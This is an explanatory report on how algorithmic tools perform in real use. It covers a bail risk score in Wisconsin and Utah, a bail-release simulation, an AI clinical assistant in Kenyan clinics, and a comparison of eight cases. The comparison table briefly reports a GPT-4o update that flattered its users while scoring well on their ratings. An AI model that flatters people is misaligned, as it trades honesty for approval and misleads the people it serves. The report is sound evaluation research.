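To judge a bail decision, an evaluator has to know how the defendant would have behaved on a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues count a signature bond as correct if the defendant then stays out of trouble, and cash bail as correct if the defendant would have gotten into trouble on a signature bond. Court records show how defendants released on signature bonds behaved, but not how those given cash bail would have behaved without it. This is known as the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes an evaluator can observe.

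Using people with similar records to estimate what those given cash bail would have done on a signature bond can mislead. Suppose 100 people have the same risk score, and a judge sets cash bail for 30 of them, partly because of what they said at the hearing. The other 70 get signature bonds, and 20% of them commit a new crime. An evaluator who assumes the same rate for the 30 will conclude that 24 of them would not have offended, and will count those bail decisions as mistakes. But if the judge noticed a real warning sign and half of the 30 would have offended, only 15 of the decisions were mistakes.

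### Why the missing outcomes cancel

Random assignment lets researchers compare decisions with and without the PSA without filling that gap. Let b be the share of arrested people who would have no new arrest on a signature bond. Nobody knows b, but it is the same in both groups apart from chance, because only the last digit of the case number separates them. Everyone in this share gets either a signature bond or needless cash bail, so

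needless cash bail = b − share with a signature bond and no new arrest.

The misclassification rate, the share of all decisions that are wrong, adds the opposite mistake:

misclassification = share with a signature bond and a new arrest + b − share with a signature bond and no new arrest.

In the data that Imai and colleagues published in 2020, 211 of the 943 people in the group without the PSA had a signature bond and a new arrest, and 494 had a signature bond and no new arrest. In the group with the PSA, the counts were 202 and 503 out of 948. The misclassification rates are therefore

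without the PSA: 22.38% + b − 52.39% = b − 30.01%

with the PSA: 21.31% + b − 53.06% = b − 31.75%.

Subtracting one rate from the other removes b and leaves a difference of 1.74 percentage points in favour of the PSA. The rates are about 40% and 38% if b is 70%, and about 30% and 28% if b is 60%. The trial data cannot establish which pair is right, but the difference is the same in both.

The calculation requires that the PSA affects people only through the judge's decision. This could fail if, for example, someone behaved differently after hearing from the judge that they had a high risk score. The calculation also requires that seeing the PSA in one case doesn't change the judge's decisions in others. The researchers kept only first arrests to make this more plausible, but judges may still have applied what they learned from the PSA to cases without it, which would shrink the measured effect.

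### No measurable improvement

The same calculation for all three outcomes, with the 2020 data, gives the following changes. A minus sign means fewer mistakes with the PSA.

| Outcome | Change in misclassification, percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Missed court date | +0.8 | −6.6 to +8.1 |
| New arrest | −1.7 | −9.0 to +5.5 |
| New violent arrest | +2.0 | −3.0 to +7.0 |

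All three intervals include zero. Ben-Michael and colleagues reached the same conclusion with slightly updated data and a method that accounts for people's age, charges and criminal record. They also examined needless bail and misplaced signature bonds separately and found no significant change in either.

The simple intervals are consistent with either a benefit or a harm of several points, which would matter to a county that holds thousands of bail hearings. If the remaining cases resemble the first 40%, the margin of error for new arrests should shrink from about 7 points to under 5.

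Ben-Michael and colleagues searched for the best rule for when to show judges the PSA, with the aim of predicting new arrests. The rule they found would show it only when the scores were fairly high and the violence flag was set, and would cut misclassification by about one percentage point.

Other studies point to small effects. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, people in one laboratory experiment changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another, advice made people more accurate, but still less accurate than the algorithm. A meta-analysis of 22 observational studies found that imprisonment and reoffending both fell where courts used risk tools, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias.

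### Why the score alone can only be bounded

No group in the trial had its bail set by the PSA alone, but researchers can still put bounds on how well it would have done. Only the cases where the PSA's recommendation differed from the judge's decision affect the comparison. In the group where judges did not see the PSA, they gave signature bonds to 195 people for whom it recommended cash bail, and the records show how those people behaved. Judges set cash bail for another 89 people for whom the PSA recommended a signature bond, so it is unknown how they would have behaved on one.

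Suppose 15 of the 195 went on to have a violent arrest. The judges were wrong about those 15 and the PSA was wrong about the other 180, so the PSA made 165 more mistakes. Among the 89, the PSA could have made anywhere from 89 fewer mistakes than the judges to 89 more. So whatever those 89 people would have done, the PSA made between 76 and 254 more mistakes than the judges over all 943 cases, which makes its error rate 8 to 27 percentage points higher.

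For new arrests of any kind, which are more common, the range can include zero. If 60 of the 195 had a new arrest, the PSA made 135 − 60 = 75 more mistakes among those 195, and the total difference could be anywhere from 14 fewer mistakes to 164 more. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow these ranges by also using data from the group in which judges saw the PSA.

The researchers found that the PSA alone would have imposed substantially more needless cash bail than the judges did, whichever outcome they used. Its overall misclassification rate was significantly higher than the judges' for violent crime. The paper's introduction also reports a significant difference for missed court dates, but the detailed results report one only for violent crime. The researchers also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, a language model that is now old, and asked it to decide. Its decisions were also harsher than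 the judges'.

The misclassification rate gives the same weight to needless bail as to releasing someone who then commits a violent crime. With equal weights, bail is justified only for people more than 50% likely to commit such a crime. About 6% of the people in the trial had a violent arrest, so almost any use of bail counts as a mistake, and the harsher arrangement will nearly always look worse.

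Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with different weights. For violent crime, the judges still did better than the PSA if one needless bail was weighted at least 0.35 times as heavily as one misplaced signature bond. For missed court dates, the weight had to be at least 1.63. Below those values, the data did not show which did better, and the PSA did not clearly outperform the judges at any weight between 0.01 and 100.

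### Results by race and sex

Seeing the PSA did not significantly change how often judges were wrong about white people, non-white people, men or women. But the PSA alone would have imposed needless bail especially often on non-white people, even though race is not one of its inputs. It misclassified them significantly more often than judges did, whether the outcome measured was a new arrest or a violent arrest.

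The 2020 data also show how often each group got a signature bond.

| | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Men | 73.6% | 71.8% |
| White people | 76.6% | 75.0% |
| Non-white people | 72.7% | 73.7% |

The gap between women and men grew from 5.5 to 12 percentage points. Only 400 of the 1,891 people were women, though, and the margin of error for the change is about 9 points, so the increase could easily be due to chance. In their 2020 analysis, Imai and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the PSA made judges more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards riskier men. The PSA had little effect on racial differences. Since the PSA does not use sex, a wider gap would have to come from women's different ages and records or from how judges responded to the scores.

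### Utah, where judges were harsher than the score

A similar trial in four Utah counties produced a different pattern. In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) analysed each person's first arrest in a dataset of 9,855 cases. Utah's judges made the first bail decision from a file, without a hearing. The researchers randomly assigned people to have a judge who saw the PSA or one who did not.

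When the PSA and the judge disagreed, the PSA was usually harsher in Dane County and more lenient in Utah. Utah judges who did not see the PSA set cash bail against the recommendation it would have made in 52.7% of all cases, compared with 46.1% for judges who saw it. Judges released 18.3% of people without cash bail when they did not have the PSA and 23.6% when they did. With nearly 5,000 cases in each group, that difference is too large to attribute to chance. The PSA can evidently change how many people judges release, at least where it is much more lenient than they are.

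It is harder to tell whether those extra releases were good decisions. Among people whom the PSA recommended releasing but whose judge did not see the PSA, 14.0% of those given cash bail were arrested again within two years, compared with 9.8% of those released without it. The judges may have recognized the riskier people and set bail for them. Bail itself may also have made new arrests more likely, for instance by leaving people short of money.

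### Scoring what a decision would change

Imai and colleagues propose "triage scores" to deal with this second possibility. A risk score estimates what someone will do if released, but not whether bail would change it. A triage score would estimate the probability that a person belongs to each of four types, defined by what they would do under each bail decision.

Suppose a court assigns a harm of 1 to each new arrest and 0.2 to each use of cash bail, to account for the burden on the defendant and the public. These values are only an example, and each court would have to choose its own.

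| Type | New arrest if released? | New arrest with cash bail? | Cost of release | Cost of cash bail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | No | 0 | 0.2 |
| Preventable | Yes | No | 1 | 0.2 |
| Hopeless | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1.2 |
| Backlash | No | Yes | 0 | 1.2 |

Cash bail is the better choice only in preventable cases. A risk score cannot separate these from hopeless cases, because both end in an arrest after release. For the same reason, the measure used in Dane County counts cash bail in a hopeless case as a correct decision, although the bail prevents nothing.

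Whether judges do better with or without the PSA can depend on whether cash bail would prevent new arrests, even when average risk is the same. In Utah, judges who saw the PSA released about five more people in every 100. Suppose three of those five were safe and two would have a new arrest after release. With a loss of 1 for each new arrest and 0.2 for each person given cash bail, releasing all five gives a loss of 2. If bail would have prevented both arrests (preventable cases), setting it for all five would have given a loss of 5 × 0.2 = 1, so the judges did better without the PSA. If bail would have prevented neither (hopeless cases), the loss would have been 3 × 0.2 + 2 × 1.2 = 3, so the judges did better with it.

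With the real Utah data, the ranking also depended on the penalties assigned to decisions and outcomes. As the penalty for cash bail rose, decisions made with the PSA ranked higher over a wider range of values, as expected, since judges who saw the PSA used less cash bail. The analysis also allowed for regret, an extra penalty whenever the other decision would have led to no arrest. A small regret penalty generally favoured the PSA, but a larger one helped it less because it also raised the penalty for releasing people when bail would have prevented their arrest.

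Nobody can observe an individual's type, because each person gets only one of the two decisions. But with costs like those in the table, an evaluator only needs to know how many people would be arrested again under each decision, not which ones. Estimating those numbers requires assuming that the researchers saw everything that influenced both the judge's decision and the person's later behaviour, which is a stronger assumption than the Dane County comparison needed. It is plausible in Utah, where the researchers obtained the files the judges read, including police officers' written accounts. It would be much less plausible in Dane County, where lawyers could tell the judge things the researchers never learned.

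The 2020 analysis of Dane County assumed for simplicity that there is no backlash type, meaning people whom bail pushes towards crime. If such people do exist, the assumption makes bail look better than it is. The triage score is so far only a proposal for evaluating and designing decisions, and the researchers have not built one for any court to use.

### Who benefits when judges override a score

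Overrides can create disparities that a score does not have, as they did in Dana's city. Stevenson and Doleac studied judges' overrides in Virginia, which introduced a risk tool for sentencing in 2003 to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Stevenson and Doleac found that age, marital status and employment all predicted when judges would be more lenient than the tool recommended. Race predicted harsher departures, with longer sentences for black defendants. The tool's influence also faded over time, although one would expect it to grow if judges had come to depend on the tool.

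Kentucky recommended release without a financial bond for defendants with low or moderate risk scores. Albright's 2019 study, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, found that among defendants with moderate scores, judges overrode this recommendation more often for black defendants than for similar white defendants.

Such gaps could come from bias, or from judges reacting to facts in the case that the researchers did not have. If judges did use such facts, their overrides should improve predictions, but whether they do varies by judge. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang used the random assignment of cases to 62 judges to compare the judges' overrides with the algorithm's recommendations. A subset of the judges did better than the algorithm.

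To find out why, Angelova and colleagues collected case-report details that the algorithm did not use. The better judges were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, which is a poor predictor of whether someone will offend or miss court. The evidence is only suggestive because it comes from just 62 judges, but it is a reason not to treat overrides as either good or bad in general. Forbidding them would prevent the weaker judges' mistakes, but it would also stop the better judges from using what they know.

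### A simulation that found large gains

The best-known case for algorithms in bail decisions comes from a simulation in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a model on past cases and estimated what would have happened if it had decided whom to release. Crime, which they measured mainly as missed court dates, could have fallen by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or the number in jail could have fallen by up to 41.9% with no more crime. Similar gains were possible while also reducing racial disparities.

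To get around selective labels, the researchers relied on the fact that some judges are more lenient than others and that cases reach them at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 people out of 100 and a strict one releases 80. The lenient judge's 90 all have outcomes on record, so the researchers can use the model to pick the 10 riskiest of them to jail. That leaves 80 people, the same number the strict judge released. If 9 of the model's 80 miss a court date and 12 of the strict judge's 80 do, the model's choices were better. For people whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers tried a range of assumptions.

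Judges in the study released people with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as people with a predicted risk of 48%. They seemed to give too much weight to the current charge, releasing high-risk people accused of minor offenses and jailing low-risk people accused of serious ones. Stricter judges jailed more people at every level of risk, rather than just more of the riskiest.

The simulation found large gains where the Dane County trial found none, partly because the simulated court always followed the model. In Dane County, judges who saw the PSA rejected about a quarter of its recommendations, and their overrides were not clearly better than the advice.

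The algorithms also differed. The PSA adds up points for nine facts, while Kleinberg and colleagues built their model from many decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. This difference may matter less than it seems, because Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found mixed evidence that machine learning predicts crime better than simple formulas do.

A less obvious difference is the threshold, which the simulation can set to match the judges' own release rate, so that it tests only whether the model picks the right people. In the Dane County group where judges did not see the PSA, its recommendation was cash bail in 36% of cases, while judges set it in 25%. Much of the needless bail attributed to the PSA alone could therefore come from the county's formula for turning scores into recommendations. The same scores might have looked considerably better with a higher threshold.

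Judges may also have aims that the model ignores. Kleinberg and colleagues limited this problem by choosing a setting where judges were legally required to consider only the risk of flight or a new arrest. Even there, the case for replacing judges completely is uncertain. In a 2024 reanalysis of the same data, Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic errors in predicting misconduct. Letting an algorithm make only the decisions where such errors occurred improved results, but letting it make every decision could improve or worsen them, depending on how one weighed jail against crime.

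### Arrests as a record of crime

Most of these studies use new arrests as a proxy for crimes, but how many crimes lead to an arrest depends partly on how many officers patrol an area. Random assignment spreads this error evenly between defendants whose judges saw the PSA and those whose judges did not, so neither group should appear to do better merely because it lived in less heavily policed areas.

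Using arrests to measure crime can distort what counts as a good decision. Suppose two people are equally likely to commit a crime, but one lives where the police make twice as many arrests. A judge who treats them alike will appear to have underestimated the risk of the person in the more heavily policed area, while a score trained on arrests will appear to have rated both correctly. For this reason, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put more confidence in studies of missed court dates, which the court records itself. But some people miss court because they fled and others because they could not get the morning off work, and a judge might reasonably want bail only for those who fled.

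## An AI assistant in Kenyan clinics: better records, no clear change in patients' health

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, gave some of its clinicians an AI assistant that checks their notes during a visit. In two studies, reviewers rated these clinicians' records better than their colleagues', but neither study found a clear difference in patients' health. Clinics can phone patients to ask how they are, but so few of Penda's patients fared badly, with or without the assistant, that a difference was hard to detect.

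### How AI Consult works

Penda runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and treats everything from coughs to high blood pressure, often with no senior colleague to ask. The assistant, AI Consult, is part of the clinics' electronic records and uses OpenAI's GPT-4o. When an officer fills in a field, such as the diagnosis, and moves on, the software sends the notes to the model, which returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concerns. Yellow shows a bell that the officer can choose to open. Red opens a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge, but she can still keep her original decision.

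OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes an officer who had diagnosed tonsillitis in a patient whose blood test also showed anaemia. The officer added iron-deficiency anaemia to the diagnosis after an alert flagged the blood result. In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), the clinical officer Vyonne Njeri describes a baby with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold until a yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

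Models of this kind do very well on written cases. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026), Kenyan family physicians rated answers to 507 cases written by Kenyan nurses. All five models scored higher than local doctors on nine of 11 criteria. For agreement with medical guidelines, the models' average scores ranged from 4.25 to 4.72 out of 5, while the doctors averaged 2.86. The five models included GPT-4.1 but not its predecessor, GPT-4o.

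Penda's experience with an earlier version suggested that good advice would not be enough. Officers had to click a button to get feedback, and did so in only about 60% of visits. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reviewed 1,469 records from 2024 and found that officers left their notes unchanged in 62% of them. The advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases, but reviewers judged some of it actively harmful in 115 cases (7.8%). Of those harmful recommendations, 67 ended up in the final notes.

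### The 2025 study: fewer errors in the notes

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda had randomly given the new version to half the clinicians in each clinic. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, read the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits and marked errors in four parts of each visit.

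The results below are for the main study period, from March. Korom and colleagues report the relative fall in errors and the number of visits needed to avoid one error, and the error rates can be calculated from these. For treatment, avoiding one error in 13.9 visits is a fall of 1 ÷ 13.9 = 7.2 percentage points. The reported relative fall is 12.7%, so the original error rate was about 57%.

| Part of the visit | Relative fall in errors | Visits per error avoided | Implied error rate without the tool | Implied error rate with it |
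|---|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 31.8% | 11.3 | 28% | 19% |
| Tests ordered | 10.3% | 27.8 | 35% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 18.1 | 35% | 29% |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 13.9 | 57% | 49% |

The physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error. Agreement between pairs of raters ranged from 0.22 to 0.29, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Random disagreement would tend to hide a difference between the groups, so it is unlikely to have created this one. But the tool encouraged officers to write more, so a shared preference among the raters for fuller notes could have created the difference.

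The gains also depended on how Penda introduced the tool. In the first month, officers who had it left a red alert unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, only slightly less often than the tool would have flagged notes by colleagues who didn't have it. They made only 4.3% fewer treatment errors than those colleagues, a difference that could be due to chance. Penda then coached officers individually, showed them how they ranked against their peers and praised those who used the tool well. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%.

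All 36 clinicians who used AI Consult and answered a survey thought it had improved the care they gave. But in follow-up calls eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of other patients. That difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered the call. OpenAI paid for the study and helped to analyse it.

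### What the trial found at each level

The main outcome in Penda's next evaluation was patients' health. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult from April to July 2025. They analysed data from 9,347 patients, 4,693 of whom saw an officer with the tool.

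This is a cluster-randomised trial because it randomly assigned whole groups of patients, each made up of everyone seen by one officer. If it had assigned patients individually, officers could have applied what they learned from the tool to patients in the control group, as judges in Dane County may have done with the risk score.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and two family physicians then reviewed each reported event. None of them knew which group a patient was in.

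The table shows some of the results. An odds ratio compares the odds of a result with the tool to the odds without it, so 1 means no difference. The first three rows come from 2,000 records that the physicians rated, and in those rows a ratio above 1 means better ratings with the tool.

| Result | Without the tool | With the tool | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
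| Appropriate diagnosis in the notes | | | 1.74 (1.28 to 2.36) |
| Comprehensive notes | | | 1.68 (1.24 to 2.27) |
| Appropriate treatment plan in the notes | | | 1.71 (1.25 to 2.34) |
| Correct antibiotic use | 46% | 42% | 0.86 (0.48 to 1.55) |
| New diagnosis of high blood pressure | 5.5% | 4.7% | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.08) |
| High patient satisfaction | | | 1.02 (0.70 to 1.49) |
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 2.0% | 2.2% | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
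| Hospital admission or death | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) |

The notes clearly improved, but the rows below them in the table show no clear improvement. Median satisfaction was 4 out of 5 in both groups, and there was no detectable difference in antimalarial prescribing or the care of malnourished children. Officers with the tool classed fewer patients as at risk of diabetes (50% against 54%), perhaps because the tool helped them recognize people who already had it. This difference may also be due to chance, because the researchers tested many outcomes without correcting for multiple comparisons.

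Spending on antibiotics was about 15 US cents lower per patient with the tool, while running the model cost 4 cents. That comparison leaves out the cost of building the tool and training staff.

The physicians also reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts. They rated 91.8% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The physicians considered the officer's response justified in only 28.4% of cases, though some officers may have had good reasons that they did not write down.

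The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. According to Agweyu and colleagues, OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical guidance for the tool but had no role in the research, and two of the authors hold stock options in Penda.

### How the raw rates and the adjusted ratio can disagree

Treatment failed slightly more often with the tool (102 patients) than without it (94), yet the adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 suggests that the tool made failure less likely. Both results can be correct if the two groups of patients came from different clinics.

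Suppose clinic A treats mostly mild illness and clinic B treats sicker people. By chance, most officers with the tool work at clinic B.

| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Clinic B | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 96 of 3,000 (3.2%) |
| Both clinics | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) | 104 of 4,000 (2.6%) |

The tool cuts failures by a fifth in each clinic, but the combined failure rate is higher with the tool because three-quarters of the patients seen with it come from the clinic where failure is more common. Comparing patients within each clinic gives an odds ratio of about 0.8.

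The real groups were unbalanced in this way. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the group with the tool and 401 in the group without it, while Pipeline had 90 and 585. Random assignment evens out such differences when many officers are assigned, but the study assigned only 103, and some saw many more patients than others. The researchers therefore used a statistical model that lets each clinic and each officer have a different underlying failure rate.

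When the researchers also adjusted for factors such as patients' age and diagnosis, the ratio moved to 0.72 (0.50 to 1.03). This is the better estimate, but it depends on how well the statistical model captures these factors. The researchers report that the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool. These estimates are not independent of one another, because each clinic had only about 12 failures on average and the method pulls uncertain estimates for single clinics towards the overall one.

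Descriptions of the trial have both overstated and understated its result. Michigan Public reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures, adding that it was not statistically significant. That figure comes from the adjusted odds ratio, and the number of failures did not decrease. According to the trial's abstract, the tool "did not reduce treatment failure", which is also too strong, because the interval runs from a 45% reduction in the odds to an 8% increase. In absolute terms, Agweyu and colleagues estimate between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. A clinic manager can't tell from this whether the tool helps patients.

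### How many patients a trial would need

A larger trial would narrow that range. Statistical power is the probability that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if it exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. If the failure rate is p₁ without the tool and p₂ with it, the number of patients needed in each group is roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, the calculation is

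7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0148) ÷ 0.005² ≈ 10,800 patients per group.

The formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates, so detecting an effect half as large requires roughly four times as many patients. The same formula gives very different sample sizes for other measures.

| Change to detect | Patients per group, before clustering |
|---|---|
| Treatment errors in the notes, from 57% to 49% | 600 |
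| Treatment failure, from 2.0% to 1.0% | 2,300 |
| Treatment failure, from 2.0% to 1.5% | 10,800 |
| Hospital admission or death, from 0.4% to 0.3% | 55,000 |

Process measures appeal to researchers in large part because they require less data. Researchers can detect a change in the notes with a few hundred records, but at the trial's pace, Penda would need years to enrol enough patients to detect a change in deaths and admissions.

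Cluster randomisation raises the numbers further. Patients of the same officer tend to have similar results, because a careful officer is careful with all of them, so each additional patient adds less information. The design effect is the factor by which the sample has to grow:

design effect = 1 + (patients per officer − 1) × correlation between patients of the same officer.

The trial's planners assumed 90 patients per officer and a design effect of 1.5, which corresponds to a correlation of only 0.006 between the outcomes of patients seen by the same officer. With that design effect, detecting a fall in failures from 2.0% to 1.5% requires about 32,400 patients, half in each group. The trial analysed fewer than a third as many. If the tool did reduce failures by that much, which is close to the adjusted estimate, a trial of this size had about a one in three chance of detecting it.

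The planners designed the trial to detect a halving of the treatment failure rate, from 2% to 1%. The control group's rate was 2.0%, as planned, although Agweyu and colleagues partly blame the imprecise result on fewer failures than expected. The assumed effect of the tool was probably the bigger problem, since halving all treatment failures is a lot to expect from advice that officers can ignore.

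Outside researchers calculated that detecting modest changes in the rates of rare events such as deaths could take more than 100,000 patients, and the team decided not to extend the trial.

### Did care improve, or only the notes?

Suppose an officer always asks about drug allergies but rarely writes down the answer. If an alert prompts her to record it, a reviewer will see a better history, although the patient gets the same care. By the end of the 2025 study, the typical note was 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without. *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (2025) raises the same problem in a study of eye doctors. Busy doctors often record only the next step. After seeing a fuller plan from an AI, they may write out things they already intended to do.

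Physicians' ratings of the notes showed a 12.7% fall in treatment errors, but when Korom and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate the notes, the fall was 21.5%. They suggest the difference may be due to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people work towards it. Officers had been revising their notes until one OpenAI model no longer flagged problems, and another OpenAI model then rated those notes.

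*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test, from two clinics in Nigeria. A health worker examined each patient, wrote a care plan and revised it after receiving feedback from a language model. A doctor then examined the same patient, decided on the actual treatment and later compared the two versions of the plan without being told which was which.

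Health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and after 95% of visits they said the feedback had helped them provide better care. But the doctors found errors in about 64% of the original plans, and the revisions lowered that share by only 0.9 percentage points, a drop that could be due to chance.

For 59 patients, Abaluck and colleagues could compare the reviews of doctors who had met the patients with those of academic physicians who had only the written records. According to the academics, the share of plans with errors fell by 15.8 percentage points after revision. The doctors who had met the patients found a drop of 3.6 points, which could again be due to chance. The 59 cases were not typical, because the researchers had picked ones with serious errors or large changes. The academics may have been right, because much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled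 high blood pressure, whose future risks the academics may have understood better.

Laboratory blood tests, which provided a check independent of anyone's opinion, found anaemia in 10.9% of the patients concerned. Both the original and the revised plans left out the test for about nine in ten patients with anaemia. The feedback led health workers to order more anaemia tests, but mostly for patients who did not have the condition.

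This is good evidence that people reviewing notes can see an improvement that a doctor in the room does not. It doesn't show whether the same thing happened at Penda, where officers had different training, used a different tool and treated the patients themselves. Korom and colleagues' reviewers recorded fewer wrong medicines with the tool, and the trial's lower spending on antibiotics also suggests that some decisions changed. But the trial compared antibiotic use in only 315 patients with a fever, too few to rule out a sizeable change in either direction.

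To find out whether the tool improves care or mainly documentation, evaluators could have a second clinician examine a random sample of patients in both groups. They could also compare the notes with laboratory results, pharmacy records and recordings of the consultations. If the notes improve but these other sources show no better care, the tool is mainly improving documentation.

### Would better care have shown up within 14 days?

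Even if care did improve, most patients might have recovered anyway. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's authors, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many conditions in primary care clear up on their own. Penda's figures are consistent with this explanation. Reviewers in the 2025 study found treatment errors in about half of the visits, while treatment failed for only about 2% of patients in the trial. So most of the errors that reviewers mark can't be causing a recorded failure within two weeks. For example, a patient given an unnecessary antibiotic for a cold will usually feel better soon.

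If this is the main reason, a trial restricted to higher-risk patients, such as babies with a fever or adults with chest pain, should show a larger absolute benefit. It would also need fewer patients, because failures would be more common.

Two weeks may also be too short to show a benefit, because a baby's heart defect or an adult's high blood pressure can go untreated for months before it does visible harm. Following patients for a year and measuring their blood pressure could reveal later benefits. For blood pressure, though, the trial gives little reason to expect any. Officers with the tool did not diagnose more cases than the control group, and they started treatment in 17% of new cases, compared with 24% in the control group. That difference could be due to chance.

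The trial may have understated the effect of AI Consult if officers in the control group were already working better because of it. The trial began four days after the 2025 study ended, in the same network, so some of these officers may have used the tool until shortly before. Korom and colleagues found that officers with the tool triggered fewer red alerts over time, even on their first attempt, which suggests that they had learned from it. One clinician in their survey also described a "ripple effect" on colleagues without access. Assigning whole clinics that had never used the tool would avoid most of this problem but would require many more clinics.

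Patients' behaviour can mislead evaluators too. In the 2025 study, patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who received only appropriate ones (7.9% against 12.3%), possibly because they had wanted the medicines. The trial counted a return visit with unresolved symptoms as a failure, so an officer who follows the tool's advice to tell patients when to come back could record more failures while giving safer care. Recording why patients returned and how ill they were would help to distinguish sensible follow-up from failed treatment.

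## What the cases share and where they differ

Testing the model on its own predicted what happened in use well in some of the eight cases and poorly in others. When it predicted poorly, the cause lay at one of five steps: the label the model learned to predict, the population it was used on, the user who read the output, the decision that followed, or the outcome for the people affected.

| Case | Measure | What the model-level score suggested | What happened in use | Where they parted |
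|---|---|---|---|---|
| US health-care algorithm | Illness of patients with equal scores | Equally accurate about cost for both groups | Black patients were sicker at the same score | Label |
| Amsterdam's Smart Check | Share of each group wrongly flagged | Nearly equal after correction | Dutch applicants and women wrongly flagged more often | Population, perhaps also labels or chance |
| New York hiring audits | Ratio of selection rates | Few published ratios below 0.8 | The audits do not cover whom employers hired | Unknown |
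| GPT-4o update | User ratings | Good results in offline tests | Users liked it, but it flattered them | Label (approval stood for quality) |
| AI in mammography | Cancers found, interval cancers | Highest risk score for 87% of cancers found at screening | 85% in the trial, and radiologists found more cancers | Did not part on detection, but did on interval cancers |
| Chatbots for the public | Relevant condition named | 94.9% | Under 34.5% for people using the chatbots | User |
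| Bail risk score | Judges' mistakes with and without it | Ranked people by risk moderately well | More agreement, no measurable improvement | Decision |
| AI Consult in Kenya | Errors in notes, treatment failure | Similar models beat local doctors on written cases | Better notes, no clear change in health | Outcome |

Mammography had several advantages. Its label was a diagnosed cancer, the stored images resembled the new ones, and the readers were specialists. The trial's rules also set what happened after each score. People who ask a chatbot about a headache don't have specialist training or rules like these.

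Some of the failures could have been found without a trial. The health-care researchers worked entirely from records, so the developer could have made the same comparison before selling the product. But testing the bail score alone could not have shown whether judges would decide better with it. Measuring closer to real use doesn't guarantee a correct result either, since OpenAI's trial with real users gave a misleading one.

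### Do people usually do better with AI?

Researchers and journalists often study a system because they suspect a problem, so these eight cases can't show how common such failures are. Mondal and Bhardwaj's *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) covers 28 deployments in which benchmark results didn't match usefulness, but it has the same limit because they chose the cases. In one, a hospital model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed 67% of sepsis cases and raised alerts for 18% of patients, despite strong results in internal validation. Mondal and Bhardwaj sort the failures into poor proxies, averages that hide harm to particular groups, and short-term gains mistaken for lasting ability. The last kind is missing from the table above because few studies follow users long enough to detect it.

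Pooling experiments gives a better estimate of the usual effect. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured humans alone, AI alone and humans with AI.

The experiments used different scales, so the researchers converted each difference to Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual results. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 means a loss of 2.3 points.

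| Human-with-AI compared with | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human-alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of human-alone and AI-alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
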